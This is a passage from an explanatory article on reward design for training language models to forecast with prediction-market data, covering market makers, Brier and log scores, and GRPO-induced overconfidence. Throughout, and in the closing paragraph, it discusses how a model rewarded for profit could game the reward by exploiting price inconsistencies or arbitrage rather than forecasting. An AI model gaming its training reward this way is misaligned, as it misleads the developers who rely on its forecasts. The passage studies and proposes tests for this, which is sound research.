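In training, each question could have its own simulated market maker that starts at the recorded price. For a single forecast, the reward would equal the Alpha Score, so simulating a market maker is worthwhile mainly if developers also want the model to learn to place orders. Related contracts would have to share one market maker, or the model could profit from inconsistencies between their prices. On a real exchange, someone has to set aside money to cover the market maker's losses. Polymarket started with an automated market maker and later switched to an order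 book.

Developers could also set the reward to the logarithm of the factor by which the model's wealth grows. If the model bets by the Kelly criterion, this reward equals its log score minus the market's, so exaggerating its probabilities doesn't raise its expected reward. This no longer holds if the model can choose its bets separately from the probability it reports.

### What developers have used as a reward

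Few published training runs have used profit as a reward. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 ways of adapting models to forecasting. The rewards for event questions include Brier scores, correct answers and market prices, but none of the 18 uses trading profit.

One of the 18 methods uses market prices as the reward instead of outcomes, which may take months to arrive. Prices are available immediately, but the model gets a lower reward for disagreeing with the market, even when the market is wrong. Xu and colleagues describe a trade-off between outcomes, which give a noisy but unbiased signal, and prices, which give a steadier signal that includes traders' errors.

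Turtel and colleagues found that a Brier reward can also teach overconfidence if the training method distorts it. They tried group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that compares several attempts at the same question. Standard GRPO divides the differences in reward by the spread of rewards within the group.

For example, suppose the true chance is 90% and the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so on average it scores 0.01 worse. But after the division, the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The 100% forecast is the better one nine times out of ten, so its average reward is +0.8, and the model learns to forecast 100% when the true chance is 90%.

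With standard GRPO, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with only 8% without the division. Many of the standard GRPO forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. The most accurate version used ReMax, which also skips the division, and was trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 synthetic ones. It scored 0.190, better than the 0.202 scored by OpenAI's o1, a much larger model.

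Later training runs have continued to reward accuracy. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, written with the forecasting company Mantic, describes training gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions and rewarding it more for assigning a higher probability to the actual outcome. The trained model did slightly better than the leading companies' models.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several scoring rules as rewards for the same model, using 965 questions not seen in training. The versions trained on the Brier score and the log score each did best on the score they were trained on, and both were more accurate than the original model. Choosing between these two scores therefore seems to matter much less than choosing between an accuracy reward and profit.

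Other work extends these rewards to models that do their own research. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds up a model's scores as it updates a forecast over successive dates, and proves that the total is still highest when the model gives the best probabilities the available evidence supports. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) provides a training environment that hides outcomes and market prices from the model.

Rewarding a model for its Brier score prevents trading tricks but doesn't guarantee a good forecaster. Afifi and colleagues used this reward to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,113 Polymarket questions, with the model searching the web before each forecast. On 265 later questions, training reduced its calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, from 0.185 to 0.128. Its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but always saying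 50% would have beaten both with 0.250. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions whose outcomes looked uncertain from market prices, though those prices still scored 0.189.

In November 2026, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* reported a run on 680 questions that hadn't yet resolved, so the model couldn't find the answers online. Another language model graded its reasoning at each step against a set of criteria. This gives feedback without waiting for the outcome, but the feedback depends on a grader's opinion, which developers hoped to avoid by using prediction markets.

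No published training run has shown a language model shifting from forecasting to arbitrage. The runs described here could not have shown this, because none rewarded profit. Agha's simulation comes closest, but it did not train the underlying model. Developers could test for this shift by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one rewarded for profit and the other for its Brier score, and then comparing their forecasts on questions that have no market price.
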